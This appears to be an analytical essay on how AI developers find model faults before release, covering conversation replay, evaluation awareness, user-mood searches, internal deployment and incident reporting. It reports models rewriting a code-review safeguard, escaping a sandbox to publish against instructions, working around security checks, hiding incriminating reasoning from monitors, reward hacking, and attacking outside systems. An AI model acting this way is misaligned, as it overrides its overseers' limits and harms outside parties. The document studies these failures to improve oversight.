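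Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release would have found calculator hacking before the real release. They knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations from the whole period, so the audit found one problem out of one. By the 95% standard used for the 3/*n* rule, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

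Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was also an easy problem to find, because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study and OpenAI already knew about it by the time of the analysis. The check is somewhat circular too, because OpenAI uses the same kind of audit to make the forecast and to search real conversations. Any type of failure the audit can't recognise will be missing from both the forecast and the record used to check it.

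For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and it found none. A failure at that rate would occur about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations it examined. The conclusion depends on the team's assumption that its audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times. A good way to test this assumption would be to plant unfamiliar failures among the replies and count how many the audit finds.

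If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have contained only three or four examples, and the audit could easily have missed them.

### When a model recognises a test

An advantage of replay over written tests is that the model is less likely to notice it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

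Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For older tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records in each group as tests, often because of crude clues such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

Coding agents are harder to replay convincingly. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task, and the files have usually changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses.

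One company ran a trial on about 120,000 tasks from its own employees, in which a judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had little information, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

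The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% when the tasks were first done. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, so that its own changes could get through.

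OpenAI then set aside the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This step removes only the tasks in which a model wrote its suspicion down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. Because the graders read that reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could reflect misbehaviour becoming harder to see.

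In Apollo Research's tests, 41% to 51% of Astra's responses showed signs that it was aware of being tested, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Clues from users' moods

A replay doesn't include the user's reaction, which can reveal faults that nobody would notice in the reply itself. In early 2026, OpenAI described a way to use such reactions in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). AI models read past ChatGPT conversations and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had caused this and grouped the cases by theme. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec.

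One user had felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its epicentre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and repeated the mistake each time the user questioned it. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. A third asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request was ambiguous. ChatGPT took it to mean deleting whole rows, and the user reported losing everything. An auditor reading only the macro would have had trouble spotting the fault, because it depended on what the user had meant, but the user's next message made it obvious.

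The search worked better with more capable judges. GPT-5 was better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. The judges also flagged some faults that users had apparently missed, although the search covered only conversations in which the mood had already worsened.

Choosing conversations by users' mood is a poor way to look for sycophancy, because a flattered user's mood may not fall until long after the conversation ends. The test users of the April 2025 GPT-4o update seemed to like it. The judges reported more tone problems for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, consistent with complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. A developer that treated every such complaint as a fault could train its models to flatter again. Sheahan writes that OpenAI used mood only to decide which conversations to examine, not as a target.

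This search uses real conversations, so it happens after release. It can still help with the next release, because developers can add whatever it finds to the list of behaviours they grade in a replay.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish what they typed.

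Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private records. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the graders couldn't either, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

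In Sheahan and Carroll's test, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on replayed WildChat conversations as it had in real use. This is some of the best evidence for replay, because the conversations were more than a year old and came from models that didn't do this. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal faults that earlier models didn't have.

WildChat is much less useful for evaluating agents. In the six categories Sheahan and Carroll picked out as most relevant to agents' work, including calculator hacking, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

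The two researchers also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of these 11 were almost identical. The agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct, while WildChat consists largely of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may partly reflect the general quality of a model's answers.

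### Which releases a replay can replace

Replay needs records of earlier use, which is only a small limitation for a series of similar chat models. People asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2, and the team estimated that changes in their requests caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. OpenAI could plausibly use replay in place of an early public trial of a model like GPT-5.4, at least for finding common faults in its replies.

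Replayed conversations are less informative before the first release of a new kind of product. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI had records of what businesses sent to GPT-3, but they were a poor guide to what the public would type into a free chatbot. Similarly, when a developer first connects a model to people's email, the developer's old conversations contain no inboxes. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that replay would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

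The records also go out of date. In the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week during one model's release than between one model and the next, and the team concluded that the most recent conversations might give the best forecasts. Replays therefore cannot replace releases entirely, because companies need released models to collect recent conversations.

Very rare failures are a separate problem. By the usual formula, the chance that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations appears in a replay of 1 million is

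1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If 500 million people had one conversation each, the same failure would occur about 50 times. A replay would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including the failure at least once, and about 157 million for the same chance of including the ten examples that the team's audit might need. Developers could instead oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct the estimate afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Oversampling helps only if the old conversations contain something that can trigger the failure.

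### Replaying the six cases

The flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update was widespread and appeared in ordinary conversations, so replay would probably have exposed it. But someone would have had to grade the replies for sycophancy, which is still not one of the study's 20 categories.

Replaying conversations works equally well for detecting needless refusals. Anthropic did something similar when it measured its classifiers against real Claude.ai traffic. OpenAI doesn't include needless refusals in its 20 categories, but could easily add them.

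Replay would not have helped catch invented legal citations before ChatGPT's release, but it could have before GPT-4's, because by then people had been asking ChatGPT questions for months. The grader would have needed a legal database to check the citations. The study's category for fabricated facts would miss most of these cases, because it counts a statement only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. Replay also could not show whether a lawyer would check the answer.

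Replaying conversations has already revealed reward hacking in chat, and the Astra test shows that replay can also be used to check coding agents for it. But the earliest coding agents had no predecessors whose tasks a developer could replay.

Emotional dependence is harder to assess with replayed conversations. Testers can count the replies that encourage it, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of three, and the count doesn't measure how many people become dependent. OpenAI also tests for this with simulated users who react to the model's replies, because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange.

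Indirect prompt injection is the clearest example of a problem that replayed conversations miss. Conversations with a model that cannot browse contain no hostile web pages. A tester could add a hidden instruction to a replayed page, but anyone who thought of doing that would already have discovered the attack.

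## Can limited internal use find problems before the public does?

Replaying old conversations is little help in testing an ability that no earlier model had, but a developer's own staff can try the new ability on real work. This suggests a middle position in the debate, that some failures appear only during real tasks but a small group of closely monitored users is enough to expose them. The best-documented example is an OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods.

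### OpenAI's long-running model

In spring 2026 the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI then let a limited group use it internally, under monitoring. According to OpenAI's July account, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, it often kept looking for a way out, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

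In one case the model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

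In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time is not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been bad at. A new monitor follows each session as a whole and can pause it. Users can also see more of what the model is doing.

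OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

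The account doesn't give the number of users, sessions or incidents, so outsiders can't work out how often the model misbehaved. The contest entry also came from an internal evaluation, not from an employee's ordinary work. It is good evidence that OpenAI could find the fault without the public, but weaker evidence that it needed employees to use the model, because a long test on a realistic task was enough.

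### Two readings of the pause

OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. OpenAI had started with limited access, so it could stop and fix the model before more people used it.

Mowshowitz agrees with part of this. He praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid report, and he thinks that improving models gradually gives developers early warnings while mistakes still do little harm. But he regards this as the most classic failure in AI alignment, in which a system completes its task by means its user obviously would not want. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main cause, since the model seemed to put its goal above its instructions. He does not accept monitoring as "a medium or long term solution", because more capable models will find gaps that the monitor's designers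 did not foresee. He thinks iteration works if developers use each warning to find the underlying fault, but is dangerous if they only patch individual incidents.

Earlier evidence supports his view that the behavior was predictable. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 described how the model got round a broken security test by gaining access to the software that ran it. A tester who had read that could have given the new model a blocked task and waited to see what it did. The test would have had to be long, because the model took an hour to find a way out and would have appeared to stay within its limits in a ten-minute test.

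Mowshowitz's doubts about the repair are harder to settle. OpenAI changed the model's training as well as its monitoring, and wrote that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. But it published no figures for this. Its main reported result is that the safeguards caught more bad actions, which doesn't show whether the model attempted fewer. The best answer to his doubts would be evidence that the rate of attempts is falling, including for kinds of bad action that the new tests don't cover.

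### When internal work reaches outsiders

A model used only inside a company can still affect outside systems if it has internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions to access data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

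The form that attracted the most attention belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5's assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. The police later found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

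*Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Anthropic spotted the tip only two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News, which was 81 days after Claude sent the tip. It has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Haiku 4.5 was already available to customers, so the fault was not caught before release.

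A delay of that length undermines the middle position, which depends on somebody watching. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on monitoring internal agents had overlooked evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample of transcripts (records of what the model did).

A company that reviews a random 5% of its transcripts has a 95% chance of missing an incident that occurs in only one of them. If the same thing happens in 20 transcripts, the company still has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of missing all of them. Even when a problem is flagged, staff may not act on it. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from a separate system, which checked training tasks for flaws, as false alarms.

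Another incident went unnoticed for longer, from January until August 2026. It was one of four that Anthropic described that September, in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked the set containing the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

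In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It later tested its newer monitors on the incidents, and the ones that can block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. This miss supports Mowshowitz's worry about relying on monitors.

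Restricting internal use to a few people is not enough if the model can act on the outside world, because people outside the company then bear some of the risk. The company also needs to review its records promptly, since it can do little to protect those people if it reads the records two months later.

### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

Drug testing is a familiar model for widening access in steps. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen volunteers, then to perhaps a few hundred patients, and then to hundreds or thousands more before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Doctors and manufacturers continue to report side effects after approval.

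The later monitoring is necessary because even a large trial misses rare harms. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be one in 1,000. Some harms also take a long time to appear, or look like ordinary illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack could not have told whether Vioxx caused it, and it is just as hard to tell whether a chatbot has caused a user's emotional dependence.

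The comparison with drug trials supports starting small and continuing to look for problems after release. It gives much less support to testing a model on staff and then releasing it straight to the public. Employees resemble the healthy volunteers in a first trial, and no regulator would approve a heart drug because 50 healthy people had tolerated it. Later trials use people who have the disease. The nearest AI equivalent to those later trials is a pilot with selected customers, such as the one Anthropic ran for its browser tool. An A/B test assigns people at random, like a good drug trial, but can still measure the wrong outcome, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o.

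A drug manufacturer also can't quietly alter the molecule in a pill after approval, but OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality in an unannounced update. A trial of the earlier version would not have revealed the new version's flattery.

Internal use also differs from a drug trial in who takes the risk. Volunteers in a trial agree to take the drug themselves, but the Philadelphia police had not agreed to any risk. A drug company also has to convince a regulator that its trial succeeded, while OpenAI decided for itself when its model was safe enough for staff to use again.

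### What employees can and cannot reveal

Employees who use a model in their daily work are good at exposing its faults, as the case of coding agents suggested. The company can also keep complete records of their sessions and withdraw the model quickly.

A small group is enough to find common faults. If 200 employees each run one long session a week, and a fault occurs independently in one session in 100, they have an 87% chance of encountering it in the first week. If it occurs in one session in 10,000, the chance is only 2% in a week and about 41% after six months. By then the developer may well have moved on to another model.

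Testing with more employees would help find rare problems, but employees still would not resemble the public. None of them is 14 years old, as Sewell Setzer was. Few are preparing their own court case without a lawyer, and most have heard that chatbots invent sources. They are also unlikely to attack their employer's product the way a thief would.

Harms to vulnerable people are the hardest for internal use to find. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment also held for staff, a company with 3,000 employees would expect four or five heavily attached people. If its employees were only a tenth as likely to become attached, it would have a 36% chance of having at least one. That person would also have a strong reason to hide the attachment from an employer that monitors how staff use the model, and might use another company's chatbot instead.

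Staff may also be using a slightly different product from the public. In August 2026, Anthropic was building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than intended. An employee whose version lacks a classifier won't see the needless refusals that the classifier causes.

Staff who get a lot of work done with a model may also forgive faults that would alarm an outsider. An OpenAI employee known as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though doing so slowed its own progress. That is to OpenAI's credit, but it also shows the pressure on a company whose staff rely on the model they are supposed to be testing.

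A developer can fill some of these gaps by paying outsiders to use an unreleased model for their own work. Fifty lawyers with real deadlines would probably reveal more about invented citations than 5,000 programmers. Including children and people in crisis is harder to justify, because the reasons for wanting to include them are also reasons to protect them from an untested model.

### Records that would settle the question

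Outsiders need to know what share of a model's faults internal use catches to judge how well it works. For each model, a developer could publish a list of the faults it found in internal use before release and another of those discovered afterwards. If it listed 18 from before release and 6 from after, internal use would have caught 75% of the known faults. The true share would be lower, because neither list includes faults that nobody has found.

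Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they failed to count, and it could help here. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. A developer could compare two separate ways of finding incidents in the same internal sessions, such as an automated monitor and employees' own reports. If the monitor finds *a* incidents, employees report *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

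*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose one search finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The method estimates 60 incidents in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten remain undiscovered. This assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious incidents, more remain undiscovered than the estimate suggests.

OpenAI's July account left out how many people used the model, how many sessions they ran, and how many incidents occurred. Neither calculation means much without those figures. The company would also need to publish what share of the sessions it reviewed. For each incident, it could report who or what noticed the problem, and the dates when it happened, when it was noticed, and when the company told anyone affected. Those dates would show whether an 81-day delay was unusual.

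Outsiders also need access to some of the underlying records, because a company's first explanation can be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic described the three security incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, and suggested that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. By September, after more analysis, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

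Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. Anthropic also plans to publish regular reports on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it includes. Investigating known incidents can explain them, but estimating how many others a company has missed would require a random sample of ordinary internal sessions. Privacy is less of an obstacle to sampling these sessions than to sampling customers' conversations, although the records would still contain trade secrets.
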